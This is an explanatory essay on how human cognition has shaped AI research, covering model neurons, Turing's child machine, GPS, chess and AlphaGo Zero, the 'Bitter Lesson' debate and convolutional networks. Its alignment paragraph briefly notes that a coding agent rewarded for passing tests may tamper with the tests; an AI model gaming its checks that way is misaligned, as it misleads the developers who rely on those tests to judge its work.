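# Human cognition as a model for AI research: what it has contributed and where it misleads

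## What it means to model AI on human intelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do things that people need intelligence to do, such as playing chess, recognising a face or holding a conversation. Since the 1940s and 1950s, its researchers have used human intelligence as a model in three ways: as a goal (building a machine that can do whatever a person can do), as a source of mechanisms (finding out how the brain or the mind does something, then building that) and as a yardstick (giving people and machines the same task and comparing the results).

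A researcher can adopt one of these without the others. An engineer may want a program that translates as well as a professional translator without caring how the translator thinks. A neuroscientist may build a faithful model of a rat's memory without trying to match anybody's performance. Often, though, researchers adopt all three. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) compare current AI models with a toddler who has a new toy and may poke at it, copy another child, follow a parent's instructions or just daydream about it. By that standard, they write, models learn "essentially nothing" once their developers have released them. Their goal is a machine that learns as children do. They draw on cognitive science to propose a design, not yet built, with one system that learns by observing, another that learns by acting, and a controller that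 switches between them.

### Origins: a model neuron, a child machine and a summer project

The model neuron is the oldest borrowing that still matters. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, reduced the nerve cell to a switch that either fires or stays silent at each time step. It fires if at least a fixed number of its excitatory inputs fired one step earlier and none of its inhibitory inputs did. A cell with two excitatory inputs, A and B, computes "A and B" if its threshold is two, and "A or B" if its threshold is one. If B is inhibitory and the threshold is one, the cell computes "A and not B". McCulloch and Pitts proved that nets of such cells can compute any expression built from these operations.

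They demonstrated the method by reproducing an illusion with a net of a few switches. A cold object feels hot if it touches the skin only for a moment, but cold if it stays there. In their net, the "heat" cell fires if the skin's heat receptor fired one tick ago, or if the cold receptor fired three ticks ago and was silent a tick later. The "cold" cell fires only if the cold receptor fired on the last two ticks.

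The net could not learn, because McCulloch and Pitts assumed that its structure does not change with time. They knew that real nervous systems do change, and described learning as a change lasting enough to survive sleep and coma. In their logic they replaced a learning net with an equivalent fixed one, and they warned that this equivalence did not explain how learning happens.

Turing (1950) suggested writing a program for a child's mind and educating it, because programming a machine entirely by hand would take too long. He guessed that a machine would need about a billion binary digits of storage to do well at his imitation game, in which it tries to pass for a person in written conversation. At his own rate of a thousand digits of program a day, sixty programmers would need fifty years to write that much. He supposed that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism,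 and lots of blank sheets." Part of the education would be reward and punishment, which he defined without reference to feelings. A punishment signal makes the events just before it less likely to recur, and a reward signal makes them more likely to. Because a pupil taught only this way can take in no more information than the number of rewards and punishments, the teacher would also need another channel, such as a language for giving orders. Turing expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" the pupil.

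Turing's notebook came from the psychology of his day. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, point out that it echoes behaviourism, the school which explained behaviour by reward and punishment and which cognitive science later rejected as too simple. Infants, on the evidence Lake and colleagues review, already expect objects to persist and to be solid. This is a general hazard of borrowing from people. A researcher cannot copy the mind as such, only the current theory of it, and the theory may not last. (It does not follow that the borrowed idea is useless. Lake and colleagues hear the same faith in blank sheets in modern neural networks.)

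*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955) gave the field its name. In this grant application, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 so that ten men could spend two months on the subject. They worked from the conjecture that people can describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They took human abilities as the goal, proposing machines that would use language, form concepts, improve themselves and solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans". Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, one of the four proposers, thought researchers could build a machine with originality either by finding out how the brain manages it and copying that, or by writing a program to solve a class of problems by whatever means. He thought either approach would probably succeed eventually but did not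 know which would be quicker.

### From the model neuron to the language model

A modern neural network still consists of many simple cells, called units, wired together, but its connections can change. The units are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes on a number that depends on the total. The weights store what the network has learned, and training adjusts them.

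The usual method is gradient descent. The network produces an output, a formula called the loss measures how wrong the output is, and the training program shifts each weight slightly in the direction that makes the loss smaller:

new *w* = *w* − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *w* is the weight, *L* the loss, ∂*L*/∂*w* the slope of the loss as the weight changes, and *η* a small step size. For example, a network with a single weight might predict *w* × *x*. If *w* is 1, *x* is 2 and the correct answer is 6, the network predicts 2. If the loss is the square of the error, it is 16, and the slope is −16. With a step size of 0.05, the weight rises to 1.8, the prediction rises to 3.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. A few more steps bring the prediction close to 6. Large networks do the same with billions of weights, using an algorithm called backpropagation to compute all the slopes by working backwards from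 the output layer.

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a large neural network that predicts how a text continues, one small piece at a time. Its developers first train it on an enormous general collection of text (pretraining), then on material closer to the work they want it to do (fine-tuning). They normally freeze its numerical weights when they release it, so every user runs the same weights and conversations don't change them.

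The model can still use new information in its context window, which is the text it can take into account at one time: the user's question, the conversation so far, and any documents the user has supplied. If a user explains the rules of an invented card game there, the model can often play it at once. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it does not change the weights. In a new conversation, the model no longer has the rules unless a person or note-keeping software puts them back into the window. Dupoux and colleagues' claim that released models learn essentially nothing therefore holds for the weights but needs qualification for the context window. Research on continual learning aims to build models that keep acquiring knowledge and skills without losing old ones.

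Reinforcement learning works much as Turing's rewards and punishments were meant to. An agent, meaning a system that chooses and takes actions in pursuit of a goal, observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action according to a rule called its policy, and receives a number, the reward. Training changes the policy so as to raise the expected total

*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

where each *r* is the reward at one step and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less than near ones. Developers now train language models this way as well. In current usage an "agent" is most often a language model that carries out a long task by itself, running programs and searching the web as it goes.

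Alignment is the work of making an AI system's behaviour and aims match what its developers and users intend. A reward only approximates what a developer intends, so a developer who rewards a coding agent whenever the software passes its tests may end up with one that tampers with the tests. Turing's remark about the ignorant teacher applies here, since a developer can print out every weight in a network and still be unable to predict what the network will do.

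### Human-level and human-like

*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) distinguishes human-level AI, which performs as well as people do, from human-like AI, which works by comparable processes. People often use the two terms interchangeably, but a system can be either one without being the other.

The deep Q-network (DQN), which DeepMind described in 2015, reached human level without being human-like. It learned Atari video games from only the pixels on the screen and the score, and it matched or beat human players on many of them. George (2019), in *What can the brain teach us about building artificial intelligence?*, reports that a slight change in the picture's brightness badly damaged its play in Breakout, a game in which the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball. People do not notice such a change. George gives no figures in this short commentary,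 but the failure shows that the network had not learned the idea of a ball and a wall. He concludes that "human-level performance" on a narrow task is meaningless as a measure of progress towards general intelligence. That seems too strong, because the score was an accurate measure of performance under the test conditions, and the mistake was to infer from it that the network played as a human does.

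Rochester's own work is an early case of the reverse: a design that followed the brain as closely as the knowledge of the time allowed but came nowhere near human performance. In the mid-1950s he and others used IBM's calculators to simulate nets of neurons, partly to test a theory of how the brain forms concepts. McCarthy and colleagues include his account of the results. He had learned something about nets and neurons from the simulations and had to revise the theory, but the work had "not yielded a way to solve problems requiring originality". Too many links between neural activity and problem solving were unknown.

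The distinction also means that a system's results alone cannot show how it works. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023), which defends linguistics against the claim that language models have overtaken it, compares this to an exam in which an honest student and a cheat earn the same grade. Telling them apart requires other evidence. For neural networks, that evidence includes the amount of data they need, many orders of magnitude more than a person gets, and their failure to reproduce the errors people make while learning.

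### Why copy the brain at all?

Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) make the best-known case for modeling AI on human intelligence in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that there are a vast number of possible designs for an intelligent machine, that probably very few of them work, and that the brain is the only proof that any of them does. Studying the brain therefore gives researchers a place to start, and ideas for algorithms that mathematics and logic alone might not have suggested. They also argue that if an algorithm engineers already use is later found in the brain, it becomes a more plausible part of a general intelligence. Even if the algorithm currently performs poorly, they would take its presence in the brain as a reason to keep working on it.

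The brain shows that a physical system can be intelligent while using little energy. *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022) puts the brain's power consumption at about 20 watts and the energy for training GPT-3, a 2020 language model, at over 1,000 megawatt-hours. That much energy would run a brain for more than 5,700 years, although the comparison favours the brain because it leaves out the resources that went into evolving it. The brain's existence doesn't show whether other designs are possible or whether some would be easier to build in silicon. George notes that the brain's generality has bounds, so its existence is also no evidence that anybody can build an intelligence of unlimited power.

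George thinks AI researchers can narrow their search by studying the brain. In his view, evolution found by trial and error a set of assumptions about the world that let an animal learn quickly from few examples and still handle many kinds of task, and AI researchers should look for those assumptions. But it is hard to know which features of the brain embody them. Zador and colleagues, who strongly favour borrowing from the brain, say the greatest challenge is deciding which details of circuitry and chemistry matter and which an engineer can ignore.

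Hassabis and colleagues offer a rule of thumb, taken from the neuroscientist David Marr. One can ask what problem a system solves, what steps it uses, and what physical parts carry out those steps. They look to the brain for answers to the first two questions and set aside the third. They treat biological plausibility as "a guide, not a strict requirement", and care most about what works. The rule is sensible, but it does not guarantee much. DQN borrowed a mechanism of this sort from theories of animal memory, storing past moments of play and training on them again, but it still failed when the brightness changed.

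Temporal-difference learning, a method at the core of much reinforcement learning, is the best example of ideas moving both ways between AI and the study of natural intelligence. A game-playing program that uses it compares each prediction with the next one instead of waiting for the end of the game to check whether it was right. If the program puts its chance of winning at 40 per cent before a move and 60 per cent after, it raises the earlier estimate immediately. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed the method alongside research on conditioning in animals. An animal that has learned that a light signals food will come to respond to a tone that precedes the light, even if the tone never comes directly before food. The method explains this response because the tone predicts the light, which already predicts food. The method later accounted for a wider range of findings in neuroscience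 and helped produce expert programs for backgammon and Go.

Still, the checking argument is the weakest of the three. It assumes that a computer needs whatever a brain needs. Nearly every current system uses backpropagation because it works, although neuroscientists still dispute whether the brain does anything like it. Some proponents may also have a stake in the conclusion. Hassabis and his co-authors were trained in neuroscience, and Zador and colleagues end by asking for public money for the research they recommend.

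Unlike the others, Lake and colleagues attach a condition. They write that reverse engineering the human mind will remain useful "as long as natural intelligence remains the best example of intelligence". In 2016 they could list speech recognition and language understanding among the things that people did better than machines. Their argument weakens each time machines match people at something on that list. They also call it perfectly reasonable to develop AI without taking inspiration from people.

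### The objection from flight

For decades, engineers have answered colleagues who want to model AI on the brain by pointing out that aircraft do not flap their wings. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write in their standard textbook, in a passage Lake and colleagues quote, that artificial flight succeeded when the Wright brothers and others stopped imitating birds, built wind tunnels and learned aerodynamics. In *When Planes Fly Better than Birds*, Banerjee (2025) applies the same reasoning to AI. He argues that slow neurons, a tight energy budget and a small memory shaped human thinking, and that computers have none of these limits and so no reason to inherit the habits that go with them. He cites the Go program AlphaGo, the GPT language models and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as systems that perform very well without reasoning as people do. AlphaGo fits his argument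 less well, because Hassabis and colleagues trace part of its technology to research on animal learning.

The objection is historically shaky. Zador and colleagues point out that the pioneers of aviation did study birds, citing Otto Lilienthal's book on bird flight as the basis of aviation. According to George, the idea that flight needs no flapping came from watching eagles soar on rising air. Aviation borrowed other features too. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Learning in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) compares the curved feathers at an eagle's wingtips, which save energy in a glide, with the winglets that save fuel on commercial jets. Aviation took some things from birds and left others, which is roughly what Hassabis and colleagues recommend for AI.

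Zador and colleagues have a better answer, which is that the value of copying birds depends on the goal. An airliner doesn't have to match a bird at everything a bird does. It has to carry people and cargo fast and far, and a fixed wing is superior for that. If engineers wanted a machine that could fly through dense forest and settle gently on a branch, they should study birds. Some engineers do want something like that. *Biological Engineering* (2025) notes that fixed-wing aircraft still hover and manoeuvre poorly compared with animals, and that small machines with flapping wings now do better on precision and energy use. Much of AI research does aim at the whole range of human ability, so the airliner is a poor analogy for it.

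George tells a related joke about a researcher who refuses to look at birds, writes down a mathematical objective for flight, optimises it and ends up with a catapult. A catapult is useful and sends things through the air, but the joke shows that optimising a score produces whatever raises the score, which may not be what the researcher intended.

The single case of aircraft is enough to show that equal or better performance can come from a different mechanism. It offers little guidance on whether copying humans or engineering independently will reach a given human ability sooner. The Wrights could test a wing in a wind tunnel without comparing it to a bird, because lift is a physical quantity and follows the same laws for feathers and canvas. AI has no accepted theory of that kind for intelligence, so even researchers who don't want to borrow mechanisms from the brain still tend to report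 their results as comparisons with people.

Banerjee himself doubts the analogy for another reason. Intelligence, unlike flight, is tied to goals and values. An aircraft has no goals, and its passengers lose nothing if it flies differently from a bird. But users of an AI system need to predict what it will do and trust its goals. He suggests that a machine that reasons like a human may be easier to understand and align, though he offers no experimental evidence for this.

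## Chess and Go: programs built from expert players' knowledge

In the 1950s, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon tried to write programs that reasoned as people do, largely to understand people. In their 1958 paper, *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, they wanted a theory that would predict how well a person does on a given task, which mental processes the person uses, and what incidental things happen along the way. A computer program could serve as such a theory, because anyone could run it and compare its steps with a person's.

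Their Logic Theorist proved theorems in symbolic logic using rules of thumb they had found mostly by introspection. They gathered better evidence for its successor, the General Problem Solver (GPS), first developed in 1957. They asked college students to "think aloud" while solving logic problems, and designed GPS to match what the students said and wrote as closely as possible.

### Means-ends analysis

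GPS represents a problem as objects and operators that turn one object into another. In logic, the objects are formulas and the operators are rules of inference; in chess, they are positions and legal moves. The program uses means-ends analysis. It compares the current object with the goal object, picks out the most important difference, and looks for an operator that affects differences of that kind. If the operator doesn't fit the current object, making it fit becomes a new goal, which GPS handles in the same way. Newell, Shaw and Simon's everyday example is a parent who wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, and a car changes distance, but the car needs a battery. A repair shop has batteries, but its staff don't know that the parent needs one, so the parent telephones them.

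One of their logic problems was to turn "R and (if not P then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". GPS solved it like this:

1. R is on the left in the formula GPS has and on the right in the one it wants. A table supplied by the programmers links differences of position to the rule that "A and B" can become "B and A". GPS applies the rule and gets "(if not P then Q) and R".
2. The left part now contains "if … then" where the target has "or". The first rule GPS finds for changing connectives needs a formula that already contains "or". Using it would mean removing the same difference all over again, so GPS drops the attempt. The next rule turns "if A then B" into "not A or B". Here A is "not P", the two negations cancel, and the result is "(P or Q) and R".
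3. Only the order of P and Q is still wrong. GPS uses the swapping rule again and reaches "(Q or P) and R".

The part of GPS that compares objects and sets goals contains nothing about logic, which is why its designers called it general. With tables for trigonometry, it could prove a trigonometric identity, but somebody had to write those tables. *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) describes a version in which only two subjects were finished, symbolic logic and the river-crossing puzzle of the missionaries and cannibals. The general core took up about 4,700 words of computer memory, and the material for logic alone took another 2,100.

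The approach dominated the psychological study of problem solving for almost forty years. But according to *Allen Newell* (2024), a National Academy of Sciences biographical memoir, Newell focused increasingly on the limitations and inflexibilities that kept GPS and related programs from becoming a full theory of the mind.

### Chess: choosing moves or searching through them

One of those sister programs played chess. Even before GPS, Newell had sketched a machine that would play "in humanoid fashion", as Simon put it in a remark quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Allen Newell*. Human players consider only a few promising moves, which greatly reduces the search. If every position allows thirty moves, a program that looks four moves ahead, two for each side, faces 810,000 lines of play, but only 81 if it considers three moves at each turn. Selective search copies the human player by using rules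 of thumb taken from human chess to discard most moves before the program examines them, though these rules may also discard the winning move.

IBM's Deep Blue, which relied more on search than on expert knowledge, defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Such a program plays out moves and replies to a limited depth, scores the resulting positions with a formula, and works backwards on the assumption that each side chooses its best move. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, attributes the victory to massive, deep search on special hardware and software. He recalls that most computer-chess researchers, who had been trying to use human understanding of the game, were dismayed. They objected that "brute force" was not a general strategy and that people did not play chess that way.

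Critics of large-scale search in chess were right that people don't play that way. This mattered to anyone who, like Newell, wanted a theory of the mind, but not to anyone who only wanted a strong chess program. The critics' objection that search was not a general method held up less well, since large-scale search became important again in Go, a game in which two players place stones on a grid to surround territory.

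### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's AlphaGo combined human examples with search. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the paper by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues on AlphaGo's successor, describes the original program's two neural networks. The policy network gave each possible move a probability. DeepMind trained it to predict human experts' moves, then improved it by reinforcement learning. The value network learned to estimate who would win from a given position by training on games the policy network played against itself. During a match, the policy network narrowed the search to likely moves, much as the designers of selective search had hoped to do with hand-written rules, and the value network helped to judge the positions the search reached. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in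 March 2016.

In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. It started with random weights and the rules of Go, and learned only by playing itself. Its single network took the board position and recent history as input and produced move probabilities and a prediction of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

Before each move in training, the program ran 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation followed a path through possible moves, choosing at every step the move with the highest sum of two numbers. One was the average forecast for the positions reached so far through that move. The other was a bonus proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*), where *P* is the probability the network gave the move and *N* is the number of times the search had already tried it. Other things being equal, trying a move three times cut its bonus to a quarter, so the search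 gradually shifted to moves it had tried less often. When a path reached a new position, the network evaluated it and the program updated the averages along the path. The program was then most likely to play the moves the search had tried most often.

These visit counts give a second set of probabilities, **π**, and they usually favour much stronger moves than the network's own first guess. Training therefore pushes the network towards the results of its own search, by gradient descent on the loss

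*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖*θ*‖²

where *z* is the actual result of the game, +1 or −1. If the network forecast 0.2 for a player who went on to win, the first term is 0.64. The second term shrinks as **p** approaches **π**, and the third keeps the weights, *θ*, from growing too large. A better network then makes the next search stronger, and the stronger search supplies better targets for the network.

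After three days and 4.9 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero played the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, under the same match conditions, and won 100 games to 0. It ran on four of Google's specialised chips, while its opponent used 48. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days, on 29 million games. The larger network beat AlphaGo Master, a program with a similar design that did use human games, by 89 to 11. Master had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online.

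| Program | Human games in training | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (version that beat Fan Hui) | yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo (version that beat Lee Sedol) | yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day version | no | 5,185 |

(On the Elo scale, a lead of 200 points means a 75 per cent chance of winning. The ratings come from an internal tournament at five seconds a move.)

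Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quotes the computer scientist Satinder Singh, who said the result suggests that such systems "can perform much better than those that rely on human expertise". The 100–0 score is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because DeepMind had changed several things at once. When Silver and colleagues tested the network designs separately, on the same fixed set of games, a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points and merging the two networks into one added about 600 more. Neither gain came from leaving out human games. The match against Master is a fairer comparison, with a lead of 327 Elo points.

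To test the use of human knowledge more directly, they also trained a second network, with the same architecture as Zero's, to predict expert moves from a collection of human games. This network played better at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves and the winners of their games, but the self-taught player was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. Predicting an expert's move is a different task from finding the best move, and a network trained to do the former learns the expert's mistakes too.

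AlphaGo Zero came to play well beyond human level, but it still rediscovered much of what people know about Go, including standard corner sequences. It later dropped some of these for variations that no one had known. After three hours of training it captured stones greedily, like a human beginner, but it understood "ladders", long capturing sequences that are among the first things people learn, only much later.

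### "The Bitter Lesson"

Richard Sutton, the co-inventor of temporal-difference learning, built a general argument on this history. Its starting point is that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, while researchers plan as though they will always have the same amount. He then makes four claims about the past:

1. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and researchers find it satisfying.
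3. In the long run progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even hold it back.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which uses ever more computation for search and learning.

He concludes that researchers should build in only general methods for discovering things and leave the discoveries to the machine. Besides chess and Go, he cites speech recognition, where statistical methods in the 1970s beat programs that relied on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. He thinks relying on human knowledge conflicts with relying on computation in practice, though not in principle, because time spent on one is time not spent on the other, researchers become attached to their approach, and hand-built knowledge complicates a program in ways that make extra computation harder to use. He also thinks the contents of minds are too complex for anyone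 to write down.

Go fits the pattern well. DeepMind first reached championship level with the help of human games, and the network trained on human moves led at the start and then fell behind. Sutton's "always" is harder to defend, because he argues from a handful of fields he chose himself and his example from computer vision works against him. He lists symmetries among the things researchers should stop building in, yet he says modern vision networks use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances", and such invariances are built-in symmetries.

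Within a week, the roboticist Rodney Brooks attacked this part of the argument in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He noted that people design convolutional networks to recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture. Making a network learn this for itself would take many times more computation. He also described a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with bits of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People know that stop signs are red, and they perceive the red under changing light. Enough labelled pictures could teach a network the same thing, but Brooks argued that people would then be putting the knowledge into the labels instead of the program, which he called "sleight of hand".

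He also objected to the resources that networks required. They needed far more examples than people do, and only very large companies could pay for the training. Chips were improving more slowly than before, and the computers in a self-driving car used about 2,500 watts, over a hundred times as much as a brain. He wanted researchers to count everything a solution requires, including human ingenuity.

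AlphaGo Zero supports Brooks's point about human ingenuity. People designed its search procedure and loss function, and their changes to the network design added about 1,200 Elo points. But Sutton can accept this, because he said in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that researchers do need "fancy algorithms", provided that the algorithms scale with computation. Most of Brooks's examples of design work meet that condition. The objections about cost don't refute Sutton's historical claim either, since an expensive method can still win. The two men's real disagreement is over building in knowledge of the world, such as the fact that an object stays the same object when it moves, and the success of convolutional networks favours Brooks on this point.

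### Language models: for or against?

A language model fits Sutton's argument in that nobody writes rules of grammar into it and it relies on a general learning method with enormous computation. The economist DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, wrote that Sutton's recipe "keeps winning", although he wondered where its limits lie. But everything the model learns in pretraining comes from text, most of it written by people, so it learns from human examples, as the policy network in the first AlphaGo did.

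Sutton himself answered in 2026 that language models are both a positive and a negative example. They let developers use vast amounts of computation by taking in the whole internet. But the internet is finite and far smaller than the world, so he expects their reliance on human knowledge to hold them back eventually. He called synthetic data, which is training material generated by programs, "a big mistake" because those programs will be much simpler than the world. Khurram Javed, his former student and the co-founder of his company Oak Lab, added that people still have to decide which synthetic data is good. One of the hosts objected that some self-driving companies train effectively and mostly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers had to keep correcting the simulators by hand.

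This is a forecast, which Sutton supports by pointing to the size of the world, not to any measured slowdown. Current practice also resembles the AlphaGo of 2016 more than either extreme, since developers start with human examples and then apply reinforcement learning. That method was enough to beat Lee Sedol, but the win doesn't show whether it will keep working for language models. Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can generate and score any number of games without human help. Sutton puts mathematics in the same class because a proof checker can verify each step. Much of what people want from an assistant can't be checked automatically in this way.

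### What people know and how they learn

Sutton does not object to human intelligence as a model, but he wants machines that "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". On the podcast he called animal learning a source of inspiration, though not a constraint, and pointed out that nobody teaches a child to walk by supplying the correct muscle movements. When the hosts objected that squirrels can't prove theorems and that people learn to do so at school, he replied that school is a tiny fraction of what people learn. Even a pupil who hears that the capital of France is Paris must work out how to move her mouth to say it.

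So Sutton rejects copying what people know and favours copying how they learn. GPS fits neither description neatly. Its designers kept subject knowledge out of its core, as Sutton would want, but built in a human way of reasoning. He rejects that too, warning against "building in how we think we think". His position is closer to Turing's child machine, which would get its abilities from experience.

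AlphaGo Zero is good evidence against building human knowledge into a program, at least for a game with fixed rules, but it is much weaker evidence that programs should learn the way people do. Someone who played ten games of Go every day for fifty years would finish about 180,000, and AlphaGo Zero played nearly 27 times that many in its first three days.

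## Image recognition: networks modelled on the visual cortex

The convolutional networks that Brooks used as a counterexample to "The Bitter Lesson" descend from experiments on cats. In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from single cells in a cat's visual cortex, the part of the brain's outer layer that processes signals from the eyes, using a loudspeaker to make each cell's firing audible. They showed the cat spots of light and dark, but the cells stayed silent. After several hours on one cell, they inserted a glass slide with a black dot into the projector, and the cell "went off like a machine gun", as Hubel later said (quoted in *The life of the cortical column*). The cell was responding to the thin line of shadow cast by the edge of the slide, not to the dot. Cells in this area respond to lines, particularly lines at specific angles.

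Hubel and Wiesel called a cell simple if it responded to a line at one angle in one place, and complex if it kept responding when the line moved a little. They proposed that the cortex works in stages, with simple cells feeding complex cells, which feed further cells. At each stage the cells respond to a more complicated pattern, cover a larger part of the image and depend less on the pattern's exact position.

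### The Neocognitron

*Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) turned this hierarchy into a neural network. Fukushima, who worked at the research laboratories of the Japanese broadcaster NHK, wanted to learn more about how the brain recognises patterns and to build a better machine for reading characters. The machines of the time read faster than people but made far more mistakes, and most needed the character to be in a standard position.

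The Neocognitron alternates two kinds of layer. Each cell in an S-layer, modelled on simple cells, detects a feature at one place. Each cell in the following C-layer, modelled on complex cells, receives signals from a small neighbourhood of S-cells that all detect the same feature, and responds if at least one of them does. In Fukushima's example, one group of S-cells detects the peak of a capital A. If the letter moves slightly, a different S-cell detects the peak but the same C-cell responds. A cell in the next S-layer responds only when the peak and two other parts of the letter appear in roughly the right arrangement. Tolerance to such shifts grows from layer to layer, until one cell in the last layer responds to an A anywhere in the image.

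For this to work, the network needs peak detectors for every part of the image. Fukushima therefore gave all the S-cells in a group identical connections, so that each cell detected the same feature in a different place. The network learned without labels. Whenever it received a pattern, the program found the S-cells that responded most strongly and picked at most one from each group. It strengthened that cell's connections to the active inputs, then made the same change to every other cell in the group.

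Fukushima tested his network on images of 16 by 16 pixels. After he had shown it each digit from 0 to 4 twenty times, in random positions, every digit activated its own output cell and no other, even when he shifted, distorted or partly erased the digit. With all ten digits, the network succeeded only if he tuned it carefully and presented the digits skilfully. He suspected that it needed more groups of cells, but his computer did not have enough memory for him to test this.

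Fukushima acknowledged that Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy did not hold in its original form, because some complex cells receive signals from the relay station below the cortex without any simple cells in between. He also acknowledged that nobody knew whether real cells keep their connections identical as they learn. *Beyond Rehabilitation of Acuity, Ocular Alignment, and Binocularity in Infantile Strabismus* describes later measurements from inside the cells, which showed that each one takes in an area six to eight times larger than researchers had thought. The network could still recognise digits, since for engineering purposes the hierarchy only had to suit images, even if it did not describe the cat's visual cortex accurately.

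### Convolution and weight sharing

Yann LeCun and others kept this layout but trained it by backpropagation. Their networks are named after convolution, the operation that replaces Fukushima's groups of identical cells. Convolution uses a filter, which is a small grid of weights. The program lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel's brightness by the weight on top of it, and adds up the products. It then moves the filter by one pixel and repeats the calculation.

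A 3 by 3 filter might have weights of −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and 1 in the right. Each weight is multiplied by the brightness of the pixel under it, and the results are added. The total is 3 over a patch that is dark (0) in its left and middle columns and bright (1) in its right column, and 0 over a uniformly bright patch. High totals therefore mark vertical edges, much as the firing of a simple cell does. In a real network, gradient descent sets the weights.

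*Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes LeNet-5, a network whose first layer applies six filters of 5 by 5 weights to an image of 32 by 32 pixels. Each filter fits into 28 positions across and 28 down, so it produces 784 outputs, and the six together produce 4,704. Each filter has 26 numbers to learn, its 25 weights and a constant added to the weighted sum, so the layer has 156. In a fully connected layer, every output would have its own weight for each of the 1,024 pixels.

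| First layer with 4,704 outputs | Numbers to learn |
|---|---|
| Every output uses every pixel | 4,821,600 |
| Every output uses one 5×5 patch, with weights of its own | 122,304 |
| Every output uses one 5×5 patch, and each filter's weights are the same everywhere | 156 |

Connecting each output to only a small patch of the image cuts the number of weights about 39-fold, and sharing the weights across patches cuts it another 784-fold. Weight sharing gives the larger reduction, but Fukushima could not confirm that it occurs in any real nervous system.

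LeCun and colleagues explain why a smaller total helps. A trained network makes more errors on new examples than on those it trained on, and the gap is roughly

*E*(new) − *E*(training) = *k*(*h*/*P*)^*α*

where *P* is the number of training examples, *h* is the network's capacity (loosely, how many different patterns it could fit), *k* is a constant and *α* lies between 0.5 and 1. Halving the capacity narrows the gap as much as doubling the number of examples. But a network with less capacity may also fit its training examples less well, and more data does not remove that cost. The formula is only a rough guide, particularly for today's very large networks, but it gives a reason to expect built-in structure to matter most when examples are few.

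LeNet-5 went into commercial use in NCR's cheque-reading machines. LeCun and colleagues put the workload at several million cheques a day in one passage and millions a month in another. In their comparison of methods for recognising handwritten digits, convolutional networks performed best.

### What did not come from the brain

The training method, backpropagation, had a different origin. LeCun and colleagues trace its basic idea to the control theory of the early 1960s, the mathematics of steering machines and processes. Psychologists and neuroscientists had proposed hierarchies of feature detectors but could not explain how these might be learned. Fukushima had offered a learning rule loosely inspired by biology. Replacing it with backpropagation meant returning to supervised training, in which each image needs a correct label.

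The engineers also left out a good deal of known anatomy. In primates, later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones, and cells within an area influence each other. Standard convolutional networks have neither kind of connection.

### AlexNet

In the 2012 ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. The main score was the top-5 error, the share of photographs for which the correct label was not among a program's five best guesses. A convolutional network now known as AlexNet won with an error of 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up, which averaged several classifiers built on hand-designed image features.

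The winning entry was an average of seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger collection of 15 million images. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017), a reprint of their 2012 paper, reports that a single network trained only on the contest's photographs still had an error of 18.2 per cent. Averaging therefore accounts for little of the lead.

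AlexNet had 60 million weights and only 1.2 million labelled photographs to learn them from. Krizhevsky and colleagues enlarged the training set by cropping and mirroring each photograph in up to 2,048 ways. They also justified convolution by the shortage of data, writing that a network needs "lots of prior knowledge to compensate for all the data we do not have". They expected that the best possible convolutional network would probably do slightly worse than the best possible network without convolution.

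AlexNet also used a mechanism borrowed from neurons, in which strongly active units suppress their neighbours, and this lowered its top-5 error by 1.2 percentage points. After training, many of its 96 first-layer filters responded to edges at particular angles, and others to blobs of colour, although nobody had programmed them to. This is good evidence that Hubel and Wiesel had discovered something about images in general, not just about cats.

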